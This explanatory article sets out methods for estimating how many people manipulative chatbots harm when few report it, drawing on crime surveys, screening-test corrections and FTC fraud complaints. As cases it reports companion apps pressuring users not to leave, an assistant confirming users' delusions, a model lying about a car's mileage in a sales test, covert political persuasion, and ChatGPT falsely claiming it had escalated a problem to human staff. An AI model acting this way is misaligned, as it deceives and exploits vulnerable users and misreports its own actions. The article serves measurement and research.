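# Estimating how many people are harmed by manipulative chatbots when few of them report it

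## What is being counted

Chatbots built on large language models now talk with hundreds of millions of people about their work, health, purchases and private lives. In some of those conversations, the chatbot deceives the user or exploits a weakness in the user's judgment, and the user ends up worse off. Few of these users tell the developer, a regulator or anyone else who keeps records, so recorded cases are a poor guide to the number of people harmed, and that number has to be estimated. Most of the methods come from criminologists and epidemiologists, who have long estimated unreported crime and undiagnosed illness. Researchers need to decide what to count before choosing a method, because "people harmed by manipulative chatbots" can refer to quantities that differ more than a hundredfold.

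### Manipulation, deception and harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats manipulation as one form of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh these, while manipulation bypasses that judgment by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That may be too narrow. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, catalogued 37 manipulative design patterns in chatbots. In their view, quoted in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, such patterns can work even on users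 who know they are talking to a machine.

These definitions also depend on purpose, which nobody can observe in a chatbot. A user who loses savings to false advice is harmed whatever its purpose. For counting, manipulative harm therefore means damage to a user's beliefs, choices, money, relationships or health that results from a chatbot's deception, or from influence that bypasses or exploits the user's judgment.

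Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, are the clearest example. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user of six such apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. One line from this audit, which the researchers used in a later experiment, was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, built for mental wellness, produced no such replies.

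An assistant can also confirm a delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. The assistant treated coincidences as proof and answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Because the users brought the false beliefs and asked for the endorsement, a definition that required intent to manipulate would exclude these cases. The broader definition covers them because the assistant presented baseless claims as established to people whose judgment was already impaired.

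The third example is a sales bot from a simulation in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026). Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro played the seller of a used car that had run 150,000 km, and told the buyer it had "just 90,000 km on it". The car had also been in two accidents, but when the buyer asked about accidents, the model mentioned some "very minor cosmetic bumps" and moved on to the fine new paint. The scoring rule marked the first answer false and the second misleading. Counting only false statements will miss many misleading answers like the second.

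### Exposure, potential and actual harm

The car buyer in that test was a script, so the test produced a manipulative output but no victim. A human buyer would have been exposed, which means having contact with a manipulative or deceptive output, whether or not it has any effect. Any harm would have depended on what the buyer did next.

The number of people a chatbot harms depends on what counts as harm, as an experiment on shopping shows. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles first, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push those titles, 61.2% did. If exposure alone is harm, everyone in the chatbot group was harmed. If a steered choice is harm,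 the count is roughly 39 in every 100, those who picked a sponsored book but would not have done so with the search page. If a steered choice is harmful only when the person regrets it, the count is about 5 in every 100, because the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed the scheme. Only 22 in 100 reported noticing any steering, so a survey might produce a figure that matches none of these counts.

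Akbulut and colleagues call the two readings process harm and outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always does process harm because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or act goes against the person's interest. The EU's AI Act is closer to the outcome reading, since Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The DeepMind experiments, with 10,101 participants in three countries, suggest that multiplying a count of manipulative messages by some constant would not give the number of people harmed. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior.

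Potential for harm falls between exposure and outcome, and is usually as much as a transcript can show. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. They found signs of actual distortion, such as the user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%, and signs of actions that the user's own values did not support in 0.018%. The researchers looked for actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm. They also consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never come back to tell the chatbot.

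### Messages, conversations and people

The unit of counting can change a figure as much as the definition can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates in two units for the same weekly traffic. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These figures measure users' states, not whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. The share of users is higher because one message is enough to count a user, while the dozens of ordinary messages the same person sent lower the share of messages.

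The share of users affected depends on how the affected conversations are spread among users, especially over longer periods. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations are affected and that every user has five conversations a week. If the affected conversations fall on users at random, 0.38% of users have one in a given week and about 18% in a year. If they all belong to a small group whose every conversation is affected, the share is 0.076% over either period. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the logs without linking conversations to accounts. Of all these figures, "users ever affected" is the most quotable and the most sensitive to the assumption about how affected conversations are spread.

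The denominator can also change while the period stays the same. The 37.4% reported by De Freitas and colleagues is a share of goodbyes in five apps, and adding the wellness app lowers it to 31%. As a share of conversations it would be much smaller, because most users leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations with human users, one of them from the wellness app, the same researchers found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often, between 4% and 9% of their conversations would contain a manipulative farewell. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, the business ethicist Santoro (2026) describes the general problem with catalogs of AI incidents. If reported harms double, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much, and nobody can tell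 which without a denominator.

Crime statistics distinguish prevalence, the share of a population affected at least once in a stated period, from incidence, which counts events, so a person victimized three times adds three. The US government measures both through the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of people what has happened to them. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, 1.45% of people aged 12 or older were victims of violence that year, and there were 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, or about 1.6 per victim. *Measuring the Prevalence of Crime with the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Lauritsen and Rezey, 2013) reports that in the 2010 data, the 17% of victims who suffered violence more than once accounted for 54% of all victimizations. The two measures can also change at different rates. Between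 1993 and 2010, incidence fell by 76% and prevalence by 63%. Harm from companion apps is probably at least as concentrated, because their users return day after day. If so, a developer could halve the number of manipulative messages by fixing the problem for a few heavy users, while the number of people harmed barely changed.

Of those 23.3 victimizations per 1,000 people, victims or others had reported 11.2 to the police. The remaining 12.1 belong to what criminologists call the dark figure: events that count as crimes by some criterion but are missing from an agency's statistics. In *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, Biderman and Reiss (1967) warned against the term's suggestion of a fixed quantity that a good enough source would reveal. Every source, surveys included, defines and processes events in its own way, and they thought it more important to ask what a new source selects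 than how much it adds.

Recent figures support them. In 2024 the Bureau gave part of its sample the old questionnaire and part a redesigned one. The old one yielded the rate of 23.3. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a rate of 28.7 from the new one, for the same year and the same broad class of crimes. The preliminary rate for 2025 is 25.7, which looks like a rise in violence when compared with the old questionnaire's 2024 rate but is a statistically insignificant fall from the new one's. Since changing the questionnaire can shift the results of a half-century-old survey of assaults and robberies by almost a quarter, a first survey of chatbot manipulation should have wide error bars.

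### Rare events and imperfect tests

Most methods of finding cases are tests that sort people or conversations into "affected" and "not affected". The test may be a survey question or a classifier, a model that labels conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. If only a few hundred conversations in a million are manipulative, a test with 99.9% specificity will produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than the number of manipulative conversations. OpenAI compares its own problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

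The share of positive results is therefore "a bad estimate" of prevalence, as Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, put it when they set out the standard correction. Positive results come from two places, the true cases that the test catches and the non-cases that it wrongly flags:

observed share = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

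Solving for the true prevalence gives

**true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Take a classifier that flags 0.10% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. The numerator is 0.0010 + 0.9995 − 1 = 0.0005, the denominator is 0.7995, and the true prevalence comes to about 0.06%. In a million conversations there were 1,000 flags, of which about 500 were right. The classifier missed another 125 cases. Now change the specificity and nothing else:

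| Specificity | False flags per million harmless conversations | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.125% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.11% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 0.06% |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 99.80% | 2,000 | below zero |

If specificity were 99.90% instead of 99.95%, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the estimate would fall from 0.06% to zero. Few validation studies could detect a difference that small. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.95%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.06% to 0.08%.

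*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that the raw figure overstates the true rate when that rate is low and understates it when it is high. With the example's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99.95%, the change comes at a true rate of about 0.25%. The paper's formula for the margin of error shows that when cases are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, so most of the work is having people check harmless conversations. By that formula, checking 6,000 harmless conversations would leave the estimate of 0.06% with a margin of about 0.07 percentage points either way, which is wider than the estimate itself. Bringing the margin under 0.02 points would take around 100,000.

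Existing validation sets are often far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, a model correctly cleared 91 of 94 negative examples, a specificity of 96.8%. The correction then works only where the observed share is at least 3.2%, and the researchers set anything lower to zero. That was adequate for their purpose, but a harm that affects one conversation in a thousand would disappear from the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on transaction chatbots, shows the opposite failure. In one batch the check flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from that result. The same study points out that sensitivity has to be in the same unit as the observed share. A classifier that recognizes one in five patterns of failure does not necessarily catch one in five failing messages.

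The formula uses whatever cases a source includes, and there are four kinds of source. Reports are the cases that people bring to developers, regulators, journalists and incident databases. Surveys ask a sample of users what happened to them. Overlapping lists are compiled separately, and the number of names they share can be used to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Logs contain the conversations themselves, for those who have access.

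## How a harm becomes a report, and where cases are lost

Reports are the cheapest of the four sources, since people send them in unasked, but they also miss the most cases. Before a harmed user's case can appear in anyone's records, the user has to notice that something went wrong, blame the chatbot for it, be willing to tell somebody, and know whom to tell. The body that receives the complaint then has to record it in enough detail for an analyst to recognize the case. Some people drop out at each step, and the share who get through all five is the reporting rate:

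**reporting rate = P(notices) × P(blames the chatbot, having noticed) × P(is willing to tell, having blamed it) × P(reaches the right body, being willing) × P(the body records a usable case, having received it)**

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Step | Probability | People left, out of 100,000 harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that something is wrong | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| Blames the chatbot | 0.5 | 10,000 |
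| Is willing to tell | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Knows where to report | 0.3 | 900 |
| Case enters the records in usable form | 0.5 | 450 |

The reporting rate here is 0.45%, so each usable record stands for about 222 harmed people.

Embarrassment affects only one of these steps, the willingness to tell. If everyone who blamed the chatbot were willing to speak, the third probability would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the records would hold 1,500 cases instead of 450. The other 98,500 would still be missing. Of those people, 80,000 never knew that anything had happened, so making reports anonymous wouldn't lead them to complain.

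Each probability applies only to people who got through the earlier steps, so a figure from another group can't simply replace it. Asking users in general whether they would report a manipulative chatbot, for instance, mostly measures the willingness of people who have never been embarrassed by one. An average chance of noticing harm can also hide large differences, since someone who loses their savings will nearly always notice, while someone nudged toward an opinion may never notice. If chatbots shifted from swindling people to nudging their opinions, reports would fall even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

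### Noticing

The best evidence on how often people notice being steered comes from experiments in which researchers have a system steer people and then ask them about it. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about 22% of the people whom the chatbot steered noticed. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, and only 14.6% of that group reported any bias. Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less effective. It raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 18 percentage points over the search page, compared with 39 points for the chatbot that did not try to hide its intent.

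People who noticed the pushing were usually right about which books the chatbot favored. In the group with the undisguised sales pitch, 80% of the titles they named were sponsored. When the system had only listed sponsored books first, people who reported a bias guessed right 24% of the time with the search page and 38% with the chatbot, compared with about 20% for random guessing. So when the steering is faint, many people who say they noticed it are probably voicing a general suspicion.

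Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in conditions closer to daily life. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from three US states, and had them use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a natural opening came up. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

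The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Of the people assigned to the covert message, 40% never received it because basic income never came up in their conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters on economic topics.

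The researchers asked people whether the platform "felt biased" and whether it seemed to be trying to persuade them. On five-point scales, the covert group's average ratings were 0.12 and 0.13 points higher than those of the ordinary chatbot group. The paper doesn't report how many people noticed, but the averages give a rough upper limit. If everyone who noticed raised their rating of persuasive intent by at least one point, and nothing else affected the ratings, then at most 13% of the group noticed, or about 22% of those who encountered the message. With the margin of error, the limit for the whole group ranges from about 4% to 22%. Ordinary users probably notice less often, since these participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

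In this experiment the influence that people missed was also weak. The open conversation changed far more minds and raised ratings of persuasive intent by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the covert version. If this pattern were general, the cases lost at the first step would mostly be minor, but in the bookshop the chatbot had a large effect and more than three quarters of people noticed nothing. One difference may be that people came to the bookshop chatbot for a recommendation, so its influence looked like the service they had asked for.

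People also seem less likely to notice influence that agrees with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, a 2023 experiment with a writing assistant that favored one side of an argument, found that people were more likely to notice the slant when it went against their own opinion. Even among those people, only 30% noticed it, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reported two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes moved toward the assistant's position while most participants were unaware of the bias. This makes it harder to count the users whose delusions a chatbot confirms, because its replies agree with what they already believe.

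People can know they are talking to a machine without noticing what it is doing. In the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants knew they had talked with an AI chatbot even when nothing on the screen told them so. Another group saw a notice disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent, and 79% of them later recalled it correctly.

All these shares describe people a system tried to influence, whereas the reporting chain starts with people it harmed. People who notice the attempt may resist it, which would make noticing less common among those harmed. But someone who follows false financial advice may see nothing wrong during the conversation and find out months later from a bank statement. A short experiment can't show which effect is larger.

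Sometimes another person notices the harm first. One complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, came from a mother in Utah whose son was having a delusional breakdown. According to the complaint, printed in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Relatives can report a harm that the person affected hasn't recognized, but only if it is visible to others. They are unlikely to notice, for example, that a chatbot has persuaded someone to choose the wrong e-book.

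### Blame, shame and finding someone to tell

A user who notices the damage may still put it down to something else, as fraud research suggests. Some fraud victims do not think of the event as a crime, and others blame themselves for being taken in. Chatbot users can blame themselves even more easily, because they usually started the conversation and chose to act on the answer. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude found that some users like the harmful replies at the time. People can also blame the wrong company. Some complainants in the FTC's files had confused cryptocurrency services with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and others had been deceived by fake ChatGPT sites.

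Shame can prevent a report at the next step. Cross and colleagues (2016) found shame, embarrassment, self-blame and fear of stigma among the reasons fraud victims stay silent. Shame may not be the main reason, though, since Kemp (2022) found that the most common one was the time and trouble of gathering evidence and contacting the authorities. For a chatbot user with a small loss and a 200-page transcript, that trouble may well deter reporting more than embarrassment does.

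People harmed by a chatbot face an extra obstacle to reporting it, because the evidence is often a conversation they would not show a friend, and complaining means showing it to a stranger. In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,126 American adults, 13% said they had confided a problem or secret to a chatbot that they had told no one else. Among those under 30, the figure was 23%. A respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) discusses "sexual problems" and mental health history with a chatbot, with an openness that might scare people they know.

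Secrecy also makes relatives less likely to report harm. In the same poll, 9% of Americans said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member, rising to 28% among those who use AI tools several times a day. If heavy users are most at risk, as seems likely with companion apps, their families often know least about their use. Neither figure measures willingness to report, since YouGov asked about secrets and hidden use in general, and few of these people may have been harmed.

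Some users who sense that something is wrong will leave without reporting it. In the basic income experiment, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly less inclined to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend, even though they had used it about as much as the others during the study. A developer with only usage figures would see that it had lost a customer but not know why.

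People who want to complain have to find somewhere to do it. The mother in Utah went to the FTC after failing to find a contact number for OpenAI. ChatGPT repeatedly told a person in Pennsylvania, who had been using it for emotional support and to organize writing about an illness, that it had passed a problem with their files to human support staff and that help was coming. According to the complaint, no human ever heard about it. These two cases are known because both people eventually found a regulator. Those who gave up don't appear in the complaints, so an analyst reading them can't tell how many there were. A simpler complaint form would help at this step, but not for people who hadn't noticed any harm.

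### What reaches the FTC

The FTC keeps consumer complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which law enforcement agencies use to look for patterns. In mid-2025, Gizmodo asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. If roughly 18% of them were American, a common estimate, the 93 complaints amount to less than one per million US users in a year.

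Another request, reported in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, produced about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets probably overlap, so adding them would count some complaints twice.

Most of the ChatGPT complaints had little to do with manipulation. People wrote about subscriptions they couldn't cancel, bad advice on feeding a puppy, and cleaning instructions that led to burned skin. Others alleged delusions or emotional harm. In one, a person in their early sixties described going more than 24 hours without sleep while fearing assassination, after weeks of conversations in which the chatbot treated the danger as real. The FTC had removed identifying details, so the reporters could not check any of the accounts.

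Sorting such complaints is harder than counting them. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), which contains the original texts, includes one that accuses OpenAI of "deceptive claims about data deletion". A keyword search for deception would find it, but the complaint is about privacy and accuses the company, not the chatbot, of deception. Another complainant told the FTC that ChatGPT had "admitted it was programmed to deceive users". Chatbots will make such confessions if a conversation leads them to, so the statement isn't evidence of how the system was built. A third person described shaking and being unable to eat after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model. An analyst could read this as harm from emotional dependence on a chatbot or as harm from losing one that had been helping.

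Evidence can also be lost when users delete their conversations. A grieving parent wrote that ChatGPT had brought up a joke about sexually assaulting a child while they were discussing their son's funeral. The parent kept screenshots but immediately deleted all the conversations and the app. The reaction is understandable, but it removes the context someone would need to establish what the chatbot said and why.

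People who were exposed but not harmed can also file complaints. The FTC received about 2.4 million fraud complaints in 2022, and roughly three quarters involved no reported financial loss. Researchers would therefore need to count the chatbot complaints that describe actual harm separately before scaling up from them.

### When publicity raises the count

News coverage can raise the number of reports while the harm stays the same, because it affects several steps at once. A reader may recognize one of their own old conversations in a story about someone else, realize that the chatbot was to blame, feel less foolish about it, and learn where to complain. In the invented example, suppose that coverage raises the probability of blaming the chatbot from 0.5 to 0.75 and the probability of knowing where to report from 0.3 to 0.6. The reporting rate then triples from 0.45% to 1.35%, and the number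 of reports rises from 450 to 1,350.

Publicity has an even more direct effect on incident databases, the public catalogs of AI harms, because they are compiled mainly from news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to raw counts as Santoro and show how easily a claim can become exaggerated when repeated. The AI Incident Database, one of the two largest catalogs, published a blog post that called fraud with deepfakes, or AI-made fake video and audio, "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article that credited the finding to a "study", under a headline about fraud on an industrial scale.

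For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues try to correct for public attention by including Google searches for the word "deepfake" in their statistical model. But people also search more when deepfakes become more common, so the adjustment may remove part of a real increase. For self-driving cars, they judged that spikes in coverage were short and did not systematically bias the counts. I expect chatbot reports to behave more like deepfake reports than car reports, because people know when they have been in a crash but may not recognize manipulation until they read about it.

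The self-driving car incidents entered the records an average of 170 days after they happened, so a surge in new entries may describe harm from the year before.

### What the incident databases hold

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which human editors review. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it and 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happened to read. The other large catalog, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's software collects clusters of news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (potential dangers) and unrelated stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

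Both catalogs favor sudden, dramatic harms to people who speak English and can get a journalist's attention. Most chatbot manipulation causes slow, private harm, which rarely gets in. The OECD's monitor may also count one event more than once, because it processes news in four-day windows and can treat a later article as a new incident. Some entries describe no event. The OECD's *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns* summarizes several articles about what chatbots might do with users' private data, and notes that they report no concrete harm. The monitor classes this entry as a hazard, so any total that combines hazards and incidents will include it.

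Mengesha and colleagues tested what the catalogs can reveal about a private harm. They considered conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage either.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Of these, cases of individual people | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
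| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from other data, in conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, three described safety tests with no real users, and three were composites that covered many events or a general warning in one entry. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, up from two the year before. Almost all of the increase came from two composites, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas. The researchers treat database counts as a lower bound, reasoning that the true number can't be smaller than the number on record. That holds for the six individual cases, but the model's estimate for a composite could be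 too high.

The researchers calculated the figures in millions differently. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took 18% as American, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these totals by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied by the share of bad replies, which they estimated from OpenAI's tests at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

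Several of these assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, but the calculation applies it to every chatbot from the start of 2024, including companion apps with younger and perhaps more vulnerable users. The failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging, so they probably overstate failures in ordinary ones. The calculation also counts people twice if they use two chatbots, but only once if they have several such conversations in a week. The researchers judge that the estimate could be off by roughly a factor of two either way, which would put the 2025 figure between 2 and 8 million.

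The yearly totals also obscure a reversal. By the same arithmetic, the monthly number of bad conversations fell by roughly four fifths between July and December 2025, as the assumed failure rate dropped from 60% to 8%. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period. Their comparison between harm and use is better supported. Relevant conversations tripled from 4 to 12 million, while the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third.

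Dividing the 6 individual cases by the 4 million conversations does not give a reporting rate, because the databases mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits, while the estimate counts replies, many of which may have had no effect on the user. The estimate also counts conversations rather than people.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that when harms are too diffuse, private or personal for anyone to report, monitoring needs population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A survey can reach users who noticed a harm but told nobody, out of shame or because they didn't know where to report it. Users who never noticed the harm will answer "no" to a survey, so the main evidence of what happened to them is in the developer's conversation logs.

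## Scaling up complaints with reporting rates from fraud research

A count of complaints can still give an estimate of the number of people harmed, provided someone has measured what share of victims complain in similar cases. The calculation is a single division:

**number of people harmed = usable reports / reporting rate**

The multiplier is one divided by the reporting rate, or about 222 in the invented example above. In practice, the rate has to come from another source and cover the same kind of harm, the same period and the same body's records as the reports. Fraud researchers have measured reporting rates in two ways, and for small losses the results differ by a factor of almost twenty.

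### Asking victims or checking a customer list

One way to estimate the reporting rate is to ask people who say they were defrauded whether they complained. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analyzed surveys of mass-market consumer fraud that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, but only 4.8% had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that takes complaints about companies. A rate of 4.8% gives a multiplier of about 21, meaning there were about 21 victims for each one who complained to these organizations.

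That multiplier applies only to records that cover complaints to all those bodies. Thirty percent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, so a company that kept every complaint would need a multiplier of only about 3. Fewer than 1% complained to a state or federal authority, so those records would need a multiplier above 100. The multiplier depends as much on the type of fraud. Around 20% of people cheated by debt-relief schemes complained to a government body or a Bureau, compared with less than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

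The other way does not rely on victims knowing that they are victims. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Raval, an economist at the FTC, used nine closed law enforcement cases in which investigators had obtained the company's customer database. For each company, Raval compared the number of affected customers in the database with the number of complaints in Consumer Sentinel.

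| Case | Average loss | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | $40–$90 | 12.3 million | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | $30–$40 | 2.0 million | 0.70 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | $90 | 681,000 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | $60 | 304,000 | 3.5 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | $110 | 70,000 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | $2,200 | 11,400 | 28.3 |
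| Guidance (business coaching) | $1,600–$8,000 | 6,700 | 28.8 |
| PHLG (money transfers for impostor scams) | $500 | 2,600 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | $2,800 | 1,800 | 143.8 |

In the five cases with average losses of $110 or less, the average reporting rate was 0.26%. The surveys produced a rate of 4.8%, even though half the victims in the 2017 survey who gave a figure had lost $100 or less. Some respondents may have said they complained when they hadn't, and some complaints to local police never reach Sentinel. The two rates also cover different groups of victims. Survey respondents have already noticed the loss and recognized it as fraud, while a customer list includes people who never looked at their bank statement. In the invented example, a survey of people who blamed the chatbot would find a reporting rate of 4.5%, ten times the true rate for everyone harmed.

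Scaling up complaints with a multiplier from a survey therefore estimates how many people know they were harmed. Many people don't notice chatbot manipulation, so that number could be a small part of the total harmed.

### Do people complain more when they lose more?

Raval's table suggests that victims who lose more money are more likely to complain, as we would expect. Someone who has lost thousands of dollars almost certainly knows about it and has a reason to find out where to complain. Loss size can't be the whole explanation, though. AdvStrategy and MoneyNow both sold business opportunities and took similar amounts per victim, but MoneyNow's victims complained five times as often.

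The choice of cases probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, to have enough data for statistical analysis. A company with 1,800 victims can reach that minimum only if more than 8% of them complain, whereas Case B would have reached it with about one complaint per 80,000 victims. The companies that caused large losses also had few victims, so the minimum may explain some of their high rates. The low rates for small losses are more reliable, because the minimum would not have excluded a large company whose victims complained often.

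Regulators also use complaints to decide which companies to investigate. Frauds that nobody complains about are less likely to become cases, so typical reporting rates are probably lower than those in the table, and the multipliers higher.

### Differences between communities

Complaint rates also vary with where victims live. Raval matched victims and complainants to the demographics of their zip codes and adjusted for income, education, age and other factors. The ratio of complaints to victims fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same increase in the share of Hispanic residents.

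The gap for Black areas was wider in the large-loss cases (80%) than in the small-loss ones (52%). It should have been narrower if people in these areas complained less because they didn't know they had been cheated or where to report it. Distrust of government didn't explain the gap well either, since complaints to the Better Business Bureaus showed a similar one. Raval thinks lower trust in society generally may be the reason, but calls the evidence limited.

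To correct for the gap, Raval weighted each complaint by the predicted ratio of victims to complaints in its zip code, relative to the median zip code. Complaints from majority-Black areas typically got a weight of about 2. In 2015, areas where nearly everyone was Black had 30% to 40% more complaints per person than areas with no Black residents, but their estimated rate of victimization was about 3.5 times as high. Areas where nearly everyone was Hispanic had half the complaints of areas with no Hispanic residents, but about 10% more estimated victims.

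These weights improve comparisons between places, but they don't give the total number of victims, because the median zip code gets a weight of 1 no matter how few of its victims complain. They also describe neighborhoods, not individuals. In Anderson's surveys, which asked victims directly, Latinos complained less than others, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

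Nobody has measured which chatbot users complain least. They may include teenagers who hide their use from their parents and people who are attached to a companion app and afraid of losing it. If these users are also harmed most often, a developer that ranks problems by the number of complaints will rank theirs too low.

### The FTC's estimate of fraud losses

The best-known use of Raval's rates is an official estimate of what fraud costs Americans. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) takes 2.0% as the reporting rate for losses under $1,000 and 6.7% for anything larger. These match the simple averages of six and three of Raval's cases. In 2024, people who lost less than $1,000 reported $154 million in losses to Sentinel, and people who lost more reported $12.6 billion:

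$154 million / 0.02 = $7.7 billion

$12.6 billion / 0.067 = $188 billion

The total is about $196 billion, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to people aged 60 and over. The same document gives a second estimate of $31.3 billion, including $10.1 billion lost by older people, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
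|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.154 billion | $7.7 billion (rate 2.0%) | $7.7 billion (rate 2.0%) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.791 billion | $11.8 billion (rate 6.7%) | $11.8 billion (rate 6.7%) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (rate 6.7%) | $11.8 billion (rate 100%) |

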